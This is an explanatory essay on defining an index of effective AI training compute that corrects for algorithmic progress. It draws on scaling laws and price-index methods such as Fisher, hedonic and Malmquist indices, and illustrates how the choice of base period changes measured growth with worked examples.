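# Building an Index of Effective Compute That Corrects for Algorithmic Progress

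## What effective compute is and what an index of it is for

Effective compute is a measure of how much computation went into training an AI model, adjusted for improvements in training methods. It is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, multiplied by how many times more computation an older, standard method would have needed to produce an equally good model. An index of effective compute would track this figure over the years using fixed rules, much as a consumer price index tracks the price of a household's shopping.

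Without a correction for algorithmic progress, operation counts are an unreliable guide to what a model can do, and ranking models by them could easily put a better model below a worse one. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that people tend to overestimate the computation behind the company's models. Most of the Claude models it released that year, including ones that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 1e26 operations each (a one followed by 26 zeros), and many took far fewer, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026).

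### Training compute and pretraining loss

A language model is essentially a long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them until the model predicts text well. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb of about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes 2, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more. So a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 16.7 trillion tokens needs roughly 6 × 1e11 × 1.67e13 = 1e25 FLOP.

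The first stage of training is pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token across a very large body of text. All later training is called post-training. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well.

Pretraining loss is the average error of a base model (one that has only been pretrained) in predicting text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that it is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results. If the model gave one token a probability of 0.5 and the next a probability of 0.1, the negative logarithms are 0.69 and 2.30, and the loss is 1.50. A lower loss is better, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Researchers often report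 the same quantity as "log-perplexity".

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to adopt loss as a shared measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that most other techniques merely harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its base models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

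Loss has two weaknesses as the basis for an index. Scores are hard to compare between model families because they shift with the test data and with how a developer splits text into tokens, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Loss also leaves out post-training, as Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes this difference largely to reinforcement learning. An index could instead use a capability scale, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. The definitions below work with either measure, though the mathematics is simplest for loss.

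### Scaling laws

Raschka says he would love to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training FLOP instead of dates on the x-axis. That version matters for effective compute because a falling loss by itself could come from bigger training runs or better methods, and only a curve of loss against compute can separate the two.

Such curves turn out to be remarkably regular. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, in sizes from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. They found that loss falls as a power of the compute spent, provided the model is the right size for the budget and data is plentiful. Formulas of this kind are called scaling laws. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form:

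L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

Here C is training compute, L is the loss, and A and α are positive constants fitted to experiments. L∞ is a floor that the loss can't go below, however much compute is used, because text is partly unpredictable. The 2020 formula had no floor. Later researchers added one to improve the fit, as *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) recounts. On logarithmic axes, the loss above the floor plotted against compute is a straight line with slope −α.

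Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues put the exponent for compute at about 0.05, so doubling the compute lowers the loss by only 3.4%, and multiplying it by ten lowers the loss by 11% (ignoring any floor). Measuring effective compute requires running this formula backwards, from loss to compute. Because the exponent is small, a loss 1% lower corresponds to 22% more compute, and a slight error in measuring the loss, or a poor guess at the floor, becomes a large error in the compute estimate.

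### Multiplying compute by the efficiency gain

To define effective compute, pick a reference algorithm: the training method against which everything else will be measured. The efficiency gain of a new method is how many times more compute the reference algorithm would need to match it. (Researchers also call this the compute-equivalent gain.) Then

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute.

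"Method" here includes data and training techniques as well as algorithms. *AI software progress*, a page that collects the research institute Epoch AI's work on the subject, counts improvements in all three.

In the simplest case, a better method reaches every level of capability with the same fraction of the compute that the reference algorithm needs. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Anson Ho, Epoch AI, 2026) shows this on a graph with capability on the vertical axis and training compute on the horizontal axis, on a logarithmic scale. The reference algorithm traces a rising line, and the better method's line is the same line shifted to the left. Equal distances on a logarithmic scale represent equal multiples, so the width of the shift gives the efficiency gain. In the formula for loss, only A shrinks, while the exponent and the floor stay the same.

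If a new method needs a third of the compute that the reference algorithm needs to reach the same performance, it can match a reference run of 1e25 FLOP with about 3.3e24 FLOP. A developer who wants a better model can instead use the full 1e25 FLOP, and the result matches what the reference algorithm would have produced with 3e25 FLOP. The efficiency gain is 3, and the run counts as 3e25 effective FLOP. If loss follows a power law in compute with an exponent of 0.05 and no floor, the new method's loss is about 5% lower than the reference algorithm's with the same compute. A gain of this size is realistic, at least on a small scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) measured a combined gain of up to 3.5× from several known improvements in experiments with small models.

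Suppose that a year later someone finds a further improvement that halves the compute needed. If the two gains multiply, the combined gain is 6, and a run of 4e25 FLOP with both improvements counts as 2.4e26. They may not multiply, because improvements can overlap or depend on each other. The calculation also assumes that the line moves sideways without tilting, so that the gain is the same at every compute scale. However, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that measured gains depend strongly on the compute scale and on the choice of reference algorithm.

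### Frontier gain, catch-up gain and running cost

An early calculation shows how easily different quantities get mixed. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, estimated that the effective compute available to the largest AI experiments grew by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied a 300,000-fold growth in the compute of the largest runs by a 25-fold gain in efficiency. They defined effective compute as the amount people would have needed to "scale up" the models of 2012 until they matched those of 2018, with more parameters, more data and some tuning but "nothing more clever than that".

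The factor of 25, however, came from measuring how much less compute new methods needed to reach an old result, whereas the definition concerns reaching a new result with old methods. Hernandez and Brown compared later networks with AlexNet, an image classifier that set a record in 2012. By 2018 the best of them needed 25 times less compute to equal it, and by 2019, 44 times less. Hernandez and Brown recognized the mismatch and argued that 25 was probably too low. Scaling up DQN, an early game-playing system, until it could play Go as well as AlphaGo might easily have taken 1,000 times AlphaGo's compute or more, and measuring the compute saved on old results would not capture that gain.

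This definition of effective compute uses the frontier gain, which is how many times more compute the reference algorithm would need to match today's best models. The frontier gain is the right quantity for predicting how far the best models will advance, or how much progress would continue if compute stopped growing while research went on. Nobody can observe it directly, because nobody trained a 2012 model at 2018 scale. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year*, points out that if someone had, researchers looking back would now be measuring catch-up. Researchers usually estimate the frontier gain by training the old method at several affordable sizes, fitting a scaling law and extrapolating.

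The catch-up gain is the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. It is comparatively easy to measure from release dates, benchmark scores and estimates of training compute. It affects how fast capabilities spread, for example how soon a group with a hundredth of a leading developer's budget could train a model as capable as today's best.

Either gain can be larger than the other. Breakthroughs like AlexNet make the frontier gain larger, while distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one, makes the catch-up gain larger. Ho cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for 3% of the compute. But distillation does not in itself move the frontier. If the best model so far took 1e25 FLOP, distilling it produces a nearly equal model with less compute, but doesn't help developers use another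 1e25 FLOP to build a better one. The usual accounting also leaves the teacher's compute out of the student's total, which makes the student look more efficient than it is. Scher sees no principled reason to exclude distilled models, because developers will keep using existing models to train new ones. That seems right for measuring catch-up, but counting distilled models would overstate the frontier gain.

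Running cost is a separate quantity, the computation or money needed to do a task with a finished model. It determines who can afford to use AI and how many copies of a model a given stock of chips can run. In the image classifiers that Hernandez and Brown studied, training and running efficiency improved at about the same pace, doubling every 16 and 15 months respectively. The two no longer improve together in reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Scher compares two Alibaba models released about seven and a half months apart. The later one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, outscored Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct with about a tenth of the training compute, a tenfold improvement by the catch-up measure. But it cost more to run, because its price per token was similar and it used many more tokens in each answer.

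How much that step back matters depends on the purpose. Scher thinks running costs hardly affect the risk of catastrophic misuse, and cites a study in which a successful computer exploit cost about $24 to produce. But in ordinary commercial work, a model competes on cost with human workers or cheaper software, so running costs can determine whether anyone uses it.

### The case for a single number

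Three groups could use a sound index. Forecasters could project when models will reach a given capability even if spending on chips stalls. Their current estimates are very uncertain. Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. Regulators and developers who set safety triggers (levels at which extra precautions become compulsory) need a measure that keeps up with better methods, including those held in reserve. Larsen, Lifland and Westover expect such reserves to accumulate under any limit on loss alone (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). Economists could estimate how much of AI's growth comes from larger budgets, better chips and better ideas.

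An index of effective compute merges hardware and methods into a single figure, and where to draw the line between them is partly a matter of choice. If compute is counted in FLOP, faster chips count as more raw compute. *Estimating Efficiency Improvements in LLM Pre-Training* describes an alternative that starts from the hardware resources a developer has and treats what the developer gets out of each chip as part of efficiency, which suits questions about scarce chips or fixed budgets. A measure in dollars also reflects cheaper cloud computing, newer chips and fuller use of them. Hernandez and Brown report that entrants in a public contest cut the cost of training an image classifier to a set accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, while the best reduction they found in FLOP for the same accuracy was a factor of 10.

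One number can represent both hardware and better methods if two models with the same effective compute perform about equally well, whether their developers used three times the operations or a method three times as good. The example of 3e25 effective FLOP assumed this. Statisticians who compile price indices face the same kind of problem whenever a new product costs more than the old one and is also better, and they have worked on it for much longer.

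## How price statisticians compare goods whose quality changes

A price index condenses many separate price changes into one number. In national accounts its main use is to split a change in spending into a part due to prices and a part due to quantities:

spending in period 1 ÷ spending in period 0 = price index × quantity index

If spending on food has doubled and the price index for food is 1.6, people are buying 2 ÷ 1.6 = 1.25 times as much food. An index of effective compute serves a similar purpose for training.

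The standard reference on the theory is the IMF's *Consumer Price Index Manual* (2025), which six international organisations produced jointly. The economist Erwin Diewert led the drafting. His *Basic Index Number Theory* (2021) begins with Francis Edgeworth's 1888 observation that there are "as many kinds of average as there are purposes". Statisticians use several formulas, which can give quite different results from the same data.

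### Four formulas and one shopping basket

Write p₀ and p₁ for the price of a good in the two periods, q₀ and q₁ for the quantity people bought, and Σ for a sum over all goods. The two basic indices are

Laspeyres = Σ p₁q₀ ÷ Σ p₀q₀

Paasche = Σ p₁q₁ ÷ Σ p₀q₁

Both compare the cost of one fixed basket at new and old prices. The Laspeyres index uses the basket people bought in the earlier period, and the Paasche index uses the later one. The other two formulas treat the periods evenly:

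Fisher = √(Laspeyres × Paasche)

ln Törnqvist = Σ ½(s₀ + s₁) × ln(p₁ ÷ p₀)

Here s₀ and s₁ are a good's shares of total spending in the two periods. The Törnqvist index is a geometric average of the price ratios, with each good weighted by the average of its two shares.

Suppose a household buys only coffee and tea, and the price of coffee doubles.

| | Price, year 0 | Cups, year 0 | Price, year 1 | Cups, year 1 |
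|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | $1 | 9 | $2 | 4 |
| Tea | $1 | 9 | $1 | 16 |

The old basket cost $18 and would now cost $27, so the Laspeyres index is 1.50. The new basket costs $24 and would have cost $20 before, so the Paasche index is 1.20. Suppose the household likes 4 coffees and 16 teas as much as 9 of each. (This is true if its satisfaction is (√coffee + √tea)², which equals 36 for both baskets. With those tastes, each year's basket is also the cheapest way to reach 36 at that year's prices.) The household's spending rose from $18 to $24 and left it equally well off, so its true cost of living rose by 33%.

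The Laspeyres index overstates the rise by 17 percentage points because it prices nine coffees that the household no longer drinks. This error is called substitution bias. The Paasche index understates the rise because it prices a tea-heavy basket in a year when nobody had a reason to choose it. The Fisher index is 1.342 and the Törnqvist index is 1.335, both within a percentage point of the true value.

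In official statistics the bias is much smaller, because relative prices rarely move so far in a year. Diewert (2021), in *The Chain Drift Problem and Multilateral Indexes*, estimates it at 0.15 to 0.40 percentage points a year for an index that uses the spending pattern of some past year. Many agencies accept this bias because data on current purchases arrive late or not at all, and a Laspeyres index needs only the old basket and the new prices.

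The time-reversal test is one way to choose between formulas. If an index shows prices rising by some factor from year 0 to year 1, the same formula applied from year 1 back to year 0 should show them falling by the same factor. The Laspeyres index fails this test in our example. Going backwards, the starting basket is 4 coffees and 16 teas, which costs $24 at the new prices and $20 at the old ones, a ratio of 0.833. Multiplying 1.50 by 0.833 gives 1.25, so the round trip shows 25% inflation although every price is back where it began. The Fisher index passes, and Diewert notes that it is the only average of the Laspeyres and Paasche indices that does so while treating the two evenly and scaling in proportion with them.

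### Comparisons over many periods

With more than two periods, a statistician has to choose which periods to compare. A fixed-base index compares every period directly with the base period. A chained index compares each period with the one before and multiplies the results, so the price level in period 2 relative to period 0 is P(0→1) × P(1→2). Irving Fisher, after whom the Fisher index is named, likened using a common base to comparing two men's heights by measuring each from the floor, when they could stand back to back.

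The two approaches agree only if

P(0→2) = P(0→1) × P(1→2)

This is the circularity test. Given a few other mild requirements, the only formula that always passes it is a geometric average of the price ratios with fixed weights. But fixed weights don't reflect changes in what people buy, which is the same flaw that causes substitution bias. Diewert concludes that there is little point in insisting on exact circularity. Fisher and Törnqvist indices come close to it when prices and spending shares move smoothly.

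Chaining has clear advantages for goods like computers, whose prices fall steadily while sales rise. After five years a fixed base is badly out of date, and the Laspeyres and Paasche indices are likely to be far apart. Neighbouring periods resemble each other more, so the two indices differ less at each link.

When prices rise and fall, however, a chained index can end at the wrong value. Diewert gives an example with two products. One goes on sale at half price in the second period, while the other always costs 1 and sells 100 units. A real promotion of a Dutch detergent, during which sales rose about a thousandfold, inspired the example.

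| Period | Price | Units sold | Chained Laspeyres | Chained Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 10 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5,000 | 0.955 | 0.698 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.872 | 0.979 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 10 | 1.872 | 0.979 |

By period 4 all prices and quantities are back to their starting values, yet the chained Laspeyres index shows an 87% rise. The link from period 2 to period 3 uses the basket of the sale period, in which 5,000 units of the discounted product outweigh everything else. Even the chained Fisher index is 2% too low, because shoppers who stocked up in period 2 bought almost nothing in period 3. Statisticians call this error chain drift. A fixed base avoids it, but the basket becomes outdated. Agencies can also compare many periods with each other at once, but then each new month of data changes the earlier results unless the agency adopts a rule for splicing.

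### When the products themselves change

All four formulas assume that the same goods are on sale in both periods. Alfred Marshall pointed out in 1887 that new inventions break this assumption, and recommended chaining as a partial fix. John Maynard Keynes agreed that chaining helped but doubted that any method could cover long stretches of history, writing in 1930 that nobody could hope to find a rate of exchange for "gladiators against cinemas".

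The simplest response is a matched-model index, which tracks only products sold in both periods. This avoids comparing different products, but it omits any that enter or leave the market. Suppose a shop sold a laptop for $1,000 last year and has replaced it with one that is twice as fast and costs the same. A matched-model index excludes both laptops, so it doesn't capture the improvement.

Matched-model indices can err in either direction. Bajari, Cen and colleagues (2021), in *Hedonic Prices and Quality Adjusted Price Indices Powered by AI*, used Amazon's sales data to compare price indices for clothing from 2013 to 2017. A matched-model Fisher index fell by 3.12% a year, while an index that adjusted for each garment's characteristics fell by 0.98%. For electronics, matched-model indices tend to miss price falls.

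The adjusted index in that comparison was a hedonic one. A hedonic index treats a product as a bundle of characteristics, uses a regression to estimate how each characteristic affects the price, and then measures how prices change with the characteristics held constant. In the most common version, the time-dummy method, the statistician pools the products of all periods and fits

ln p_nt = ρ_t + γ₀ + Σ γ_k ln z_nk + ε_nt

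Here p_nt is the price of product n in period t, z_nk is the amount of characteristic k in product n, and ε_nt is an error term. Each γ_k is the percentage by which the price rises when a product has 1% more of characteristic k. The term ρ_t is the log price level common to all products on sale in period t, after accounting for their characteristics. The "dummy" is the on/off variable for each period that the regression uses to estimate ρ_t. With ρ set to zero in the base period, the price index for period t is exp(ρ_t).

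Suppose speed is the only characteristic and its coefficient is 0.7. A laptop twice as fast should cost 2^0.7 = 1.62 times as much. If it costs the same, the quality-adjusted price has fallen to 1 ÷ 1.62 = 0.62 of its old level, a drop of 38%. The method works even if no machine is on sale in both years, so it is most useful where products turn over quickly. Diewert (2021), in *Quality Adjustment Methods*, recommends weighting each product by its share of spending, because otherwise a laptop that hardly anyone buys counts as much as a bestseller.

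The method assumes that, apart from the error term, products are perfect substitutes once they have been adjusted for quality. It also applies a single set of coefficients to all periods. Hedonic imputation drops this second restriction. As Krsinich and de Haan (2012) describe it, the statistician fits a separate regression for each period. Each regression gives a predicted price p̂_t(z) for a product with any characteristics z, including products that were not on sale at the time. The index is the average ratio of the predictions for a chosen set of N products:

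imputation index = ∏ [p̂₁(z_n) ÷ p̂₀(z_n)]^(1/N)

The symbol ∏ multiplies terms across the N products. If these are last year's models, the index resembles a Laspeyres index, and if they are this year's, it resembles a Paasche index. The geometric mean of the two indexes treats both years equally.

The choice of products affects the measured price change whenever buyers' valuation of quality changes. Suppose separate regressions give a price of $1,000 × speed^0.7 in year 0 and $600 × speed^0.5 in year 1, with speed measured relative to a standard laptop. The predicted price then falls 40% for a standard laptop, from $1,000 to $600, and 48% for one twice as fast, from $1,625 to $849. A time-dummy regression would fit one exponent to both years and give one price change for the whole market.

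Some price statisticians prefer imputation for this reason, but Gorajek (2021) says the published arguments for switching from time dummies to imputation are flawed. Statisticians have not settled on one method in practice either. Diewert and Shimizu (2026), for example, tried eighteen approaches on two years of Japanese laptop sales.

### Computers and microprocessors

Andrew Court introduced hedonic price indices in 1939, and Zvi Griliches revived them in 1961. Both wrote about cars, but the method proved most useful for computers, where a machine a few years old might have no equivalent on sale. Researchers regressed prices on clock speed, memory and disk space. Jack Triplett later wrote a handbook on such methods for information technology, and statistical agencies adopted them. According to the economics blog Conversable Economist, the US consumer price index for computers fell by three-quarters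 between 2005 and 2018, which is about 10% a year. That is the fall in the price of a machine with the characteristics of a standard 2005 model, and few people's spending on computers fell by that much.

William Nordhaus rejected the hedonic approach to computers, for reasons that Coyle and Hampton (2023) summarise in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*. Clock speed and memory are inputs to performance, and a regression of price on a fixed list of such features goes wrong when the features that matter change, or when their effect on price is not linear. Nordhaus instead measured performance directly, in standardised operations per second. He converted the purchase price into an hourly cost, assuming a 10% real interest rate, 10% depreciation a year and 2,000 hours of use a year, and divided that cost by the machine's performance. The resulting price of computation fell far faster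 than in the official US figures.

His objection applies even more strongly to AI, where a regression on parameter counts and dataset sizes would miss nearly all the gains from better methods. But measuring performance directly has its own problems. Coyle and Hampton extended his work to 2022 using a popular set of processor benchmarks, whose publisher replaced the tests in 2006 and again in 2017. They linked the versions into one continuous series through reference machines that had scores on more than one version. They also found that different kinds of performance improved at different rates. After about 2005, the speed at which chips finished a single task grew more slowly, while the number of tasks they could complete in a given time kept growing at the old rate until about 2015.

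Microprocessors are also the best-known case of a matched-model index going wrong. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) recounts that David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel measured chip quality by benchmark scores and found that the official matched-model index understated the fall in prices once the list prices of existing chips stopped moving. A matched-model index captures improvement indirectly when a manufacturer marks down its old chips each time it releases a faster one. If the old chips stay at their original price until they are withdrawn, the index captures almost none of the improvement, however good the new chips are.

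### Treating FLOP as a price

These ideas carry over to AI training if the amount of training compute takes the place of the price.

| Price statistics | Effective compute |
|---|---|
| Price of a product | FLOP needed to reach a given capability |
| Quality characteristic | Measured capability: pretraining loss or a capability scale |
| Base basket | A reference algorithm at a stated compute scale |
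| Fall in the quality-adjusted price | Efficiency gain |

The reference algorithm at a stated scale serves as the basket because it fixes a level of capability, and the statistician can then ask how much compute other methods need to reach that level. The reverse comparison requires estimating how much compute the old method would need to reach today's capability, an amount nobody ever used with that method. In 1940, John Hicks faced the same problem with new goods, which have no price in the period before they exist. He proposed estimating the price at which nobody would have bought the good in that period.

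A literal matched-model index cannot measure algorithmic progress. Chips and laptops can get cheaper after launch, but the compute used to train a finished AI model never changes, so an index that followed individual models would stay at 1. Researchers have to match models by capability instead, as Hernandez and Brown did with AlexNet.

The time-dummy regression becomes

ln C_n = ρ_t + γ₀ + γ₁y_n + ε_n

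where C_n is the training compute of model n, y_n is its capability and t is the period whose methods it used. If ρ falls by 1.1 between two periods, the compute needed for any given capability has fallen to exp(−1.1), about a third, and the efficiency gain is 3.

For pretraining loss this regression is simply the scaling law turned around. Solving L = L∞ + A·C^(−α) for compute gives

ln C = (1/α) ln A − (1/α) ln(L − L∞)

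With capability defined as −ln(L − L∞), the slope γ₁ is 1/α, and the period term moves with (1/α) ln A. The time-dummy method therefore corresponds to the simple case in which algorithmic progress shrinks A and leaves the exponent and the floor unchanged. Hedonic imputation corresponds to fitting a separate scaling law for each period, with its own exponent. The gain then varies with compute, just as the faster laptop's price fell by more than the standard one's.

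In price theory, Diewert assumes that doubling every purchase doubles the value buyers get, because otherwise the price level would depend on how much people bought and no single index could describe it. The equivalent assumption in AI is that the efficiency gain is the same at every scale, but experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that it often isn't.

Economists have already used algorithmic progress in this way. To estimate US AI production, Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, adjust the price of training by assuming that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls by about two-thirds a year. For running finished models, they use a chained Fisher price index. In their figures, spending on AI compute rose from $36.9 billion in 2023 to $90.5 billion in 2024, a factor of 2.45, while computing capacity rose by a factor of 3.12, so the price per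 unit of computing fell by about 21%. Since they hold the rental price of each type of chip constant, this fall comes entirely from the move to newer chips, and a matched-model index of the same data would show no fall. With the threefold efficiency gain included, the price of effective training compute fell by about 74% in one year. By comparison, they say, quality-adjusted declines of 20 to 30% a year count as outliers in official statistics.

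### The efficiency gain as a Malmquist index

The comparison with prices is an analogy, but the efficiency gain has an exact counterpart in productivity measurement. *The Economic Theory of Index Numbers and the Measurement of Input, Output* (Caves, Christensen and Diewert, 1982) defined a family of productivity indices named after Sten Malmquist. A Malmquist index compares two producers by how far each is from what a single technology could achieve, and the input-based version measures this distance in inputs.

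Let C_t(y) be the least compute with which the methods of period t can reach capability y. For a run that used compute C and reached capability y, the input distance is

D_t(y, C) = C ÷ C_t(y)

A distance of 2 means that the run used twice as much compute as those methods required. A distance below 1 means that the methods of period t could not have produced the result with so little. Now take an old run (y₀, C₀) and a new run (y₁, C₁). With the old technology as the yardstick, the productivity index is

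M₀ = D₀(y₀, C₀) ÷ D₀(y₁, C₁)

If the old run wasted nothing, the numerator is 1, and the index reduces to

M₀ = C₀(y₁) ÷ C₁

This is the frontier gain. If we use the new technology as the reference and assume the new run has no waste, the same steps give the catch-up gain, M₁ = C₀ ÷ C₁(y₀).

If both runs reach the same capability, the unknown functions cancel and both versions of the index equal C₀ ÷ C₁. The 44-fold gain that Hernandez and Brown measured between AlexNet and the best network of 2019 is therefore a Malmquist index with compute as its only input. Calculating it doesn't require a scaling law, because both runs took place.

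The equivalence is useful partly because a Malmquist index requires no prices for inputs or outputs. *Biased Technical Change and the Malmquist Productivity Index* counts this among the index's main attractions, especially where prices are distorted or don't exist. Caves and colleagues also defined the index for arbitrary returns to scale and for progress that is biased towards some inputs, so the definition still applies when the gain changes with the size of the training run. In that case M₀ and M₁ differ, as Laspeyres and Paasche indices do, and the usual compromise is again their geometric mean.

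The index-number tests carry over as well. The geometric mean passes the time-reversal test but in general fails circularity, because each comparison uses a different pair of technologies. An index that keeps one reference algorithm throughout passes both. In a comparison of period 0 with period 1 and then period 1 with period 2, the middle term cancels:

[D₀(run 0) ÷ D₀(run 1)] × [D₀(run 1) ÷ D₀(run 2)] = D₀(run 0) ÷ D₀(run 2)

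O'Donnell (2026), in *Proper Quantity Indexes for Coherent Productivity Comparisons*, regards this sort of consistency as a basic requirement and criticises statistical agencies for using formulas that lack it over many periods. This is a good argument for a fixed reference algorithm, but current models grow more distant from the reference over time, and comparing them with it requires extrapolating across that gap.

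### Where the comparison with prices fails

When a shopper pays $200 more for a faster laptop, the purchase gives some evidence of what speed is worth. Hedonic regressions depend on many such purchases, but nobody buys training capability by the unit. When a capability scale combines coding, mathematics and general knowledge, its weights come from the choice of benchmarks and the statistical model rather than from spending shares. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between benchmark performance and economic value is uncertain.

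Capability also lacks a natural unit. One of O'Donnell's axioms is that doubling every quantity must double the index, which makes sense for tonnes of steel, but "twice the capability" has no agreed meaning. The Malmquist form largely avoids this problem because it requires only a judgment that two models are equally capable, and rescaling capability does not change the gain if the order of the models stays the same. Such rescaling can change the results of a hedonic regression, because its slope depends on the spacing between models. When Zhu removed six suspect benchmarks from a capability scale for models on the market, the ranking of models stayed almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but the estimated fall in quality-adjusted prices became much smaller under two of three treatments of measurement error.

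Data on AI models are also very scarce. One study of Japanese shop prices that Diewert cites used 4.82 billion observations of prices and quantities, while OpenAI's loss record covers 13 models. With only a handful of models a year, a regression can't easily separate a period effect from a capability effect, because newer models tend to be both more capable and built with better methods. One unusual training run can also shift the result for a whole year.

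Developers of leading models seldom publish the inputs either. Outside researchers have to estimate the training compute of many important models, and even industry totals rest on guesswork. Korinek and McKelvey assume an equal split between running models and R&D because they have only anecdotal evidence. Any buyer can pay a posted price, but training compute reflects one developer's decisions, including its mistakes. An inefficient run looks like technological regress unless the statistician knows that a better run was possible. Leaving out failed attempts and small experiments understates the compute it took to achieve the successful run.

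Finally, compute is only one input. A Malmquist index can handle several inputs at once by shrinking them all in proportion, but the usual measure of efficiency gain counts only FLOP. If a developer pays experts to write better training data and the model then reaches the same capability with less compute, the usual measure counts the whole improvement as an efficiency gain, even though the developer paid for the data.

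## Why the choice of base period changes the answer

When a new method's efficiency gain depends on how much compute a developer uses with it, no single number describes how much better the method is. The measured growth in effective compute between two training runs then depends on which method and compute scale serve as the index's base. This would be true even if compute were the only input and nobody disputed the measurements.

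### When the new line is steeper

A better method may tilt the line of capability against compute as well as shift it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models on a common capability scale, uses the line

capability = k × ln C + b

where C is training compute, and assumes that better methods change only b. If they also raise the slope k, the lines spread apart as compute grows. Setting the old line equal to the new one gives the new method's gain in a run of C FLOP:

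gain = constant × C^(k_new/k_old − 1)

If the slope is 20% steeper, the gain is proportional to C^0.2, so it grows by 58% with every tenfold increase in compute. The power law for loss gives the same formula, with scaling exponents in place of slopes, if both methods have the same floor. A 20% difference is plausible. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports an exponent of 0.093 for a modern Transformer, 39% higher than the 0.067 it reports for an LSTM, the kind of network that Transformers replaced.

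Gundlach and colleagues distinguish a method's gain function, which gives its gain at every compute scale, from a gain multiplier, which is the value of that function at one scale. Other researchers often conflate the two. If someone records only multipliers, and measures them with larger runs each year, one method's gain over another can appear to grow even though neither method has changed.

Gains can also shrink with scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Filtering the training data may be one of them. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a study in which filtering helped at small compute budgets, but with enough compute it was best to use unfiltered data.

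### One improvement, several totals

Suppose a developer's largest run used 1e24 FLOP with an old method, and its next one used 1e25 FLOP with a new method. In a run of C FLOP, the new method's gain over the old one is

gain = 2 × (C/1e24)^0.2

The gain is 2 at the old scale and 3.17 at the new one. The two methods and two budgets give four possible runs, and the effective compute of each can be expressed in terms of either method.

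| Run | Effective compute, old method as reference | Effective compute, new method as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Old method, 1e24 FLOP | 1e24 | 5.6e23 |
| New method, 1e24 FLOP | 2e24 | 1e24 |
| Old method, 1e25 FLOP | 1e25 | 3.8e24 |
| New method, 1e25 FLOP | 3.17e25 | 1e25 |

The middle column multiplies each run of the new method by its gain. The right-hand column requires solving for x, the compute the new method would need to match a run of the old one. For the first row, x × 2 × (x/1e24)^0.2 = 1e24, so x is 5.6e23.

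The developer went from the first row to the last. Its effective compute grew by a factor of 31.7 with the old method as reference and 17.8 with the new one, and the geometric mean is 23.8. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The first multiplies the tenfold growth in compute by the frontier gain of 3.17, and the second multiplies it by the catch-up gain of 1.78.

Both columns rank the four runs in the same order. Changing the reference method can't rank a weaker model above a stronger one, as long as both methods can reach the capabilities in question. A safety trigger set at some level of effective compute would apply to the same models under either reference, provided the regulator converted the level. But growth rates, which forecasters mostly use, can change with the reference method.

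The larger total is the product of three factors: 10 from compute alone, 2 from the new method at the old scale, and 1.58 that appears only because the developer changed both. Crediting this joint factor to algorithmic progress is no more justified than crediting it to compute, and it can be very large. Using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, Forethought compares a 21,400-fold efficiency gain between 2017 and 2025, measured along the actual growth in compute, with a 155-fold gain if compute had stayed at 1e18 FLOP. The ratio of the two gives a joint factor of 138. The compute needed for a given result halved about every 7 months by the first measure and about every 13 months by the second.

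### Chaining and the order of events

A chained index might seem to avoid the choice of base period, because each link uses the methods of its own time. If each link takes the earlier period's method as its reference, and the developer adopts the new method at 1e24 FLOP before increasing compute, the first link is 2. The second link compares two runs of the new method, so it equals the growth in compute, which is 10. Multiplying the two links gives 20-fold growth.

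If the developer scales up first, the first link is 10. The developer then adopts the new method at 1e25 FLOP, where the gain is 3.17, so the chained index grows 31.7-fold. Both histories start and end with the same runs.

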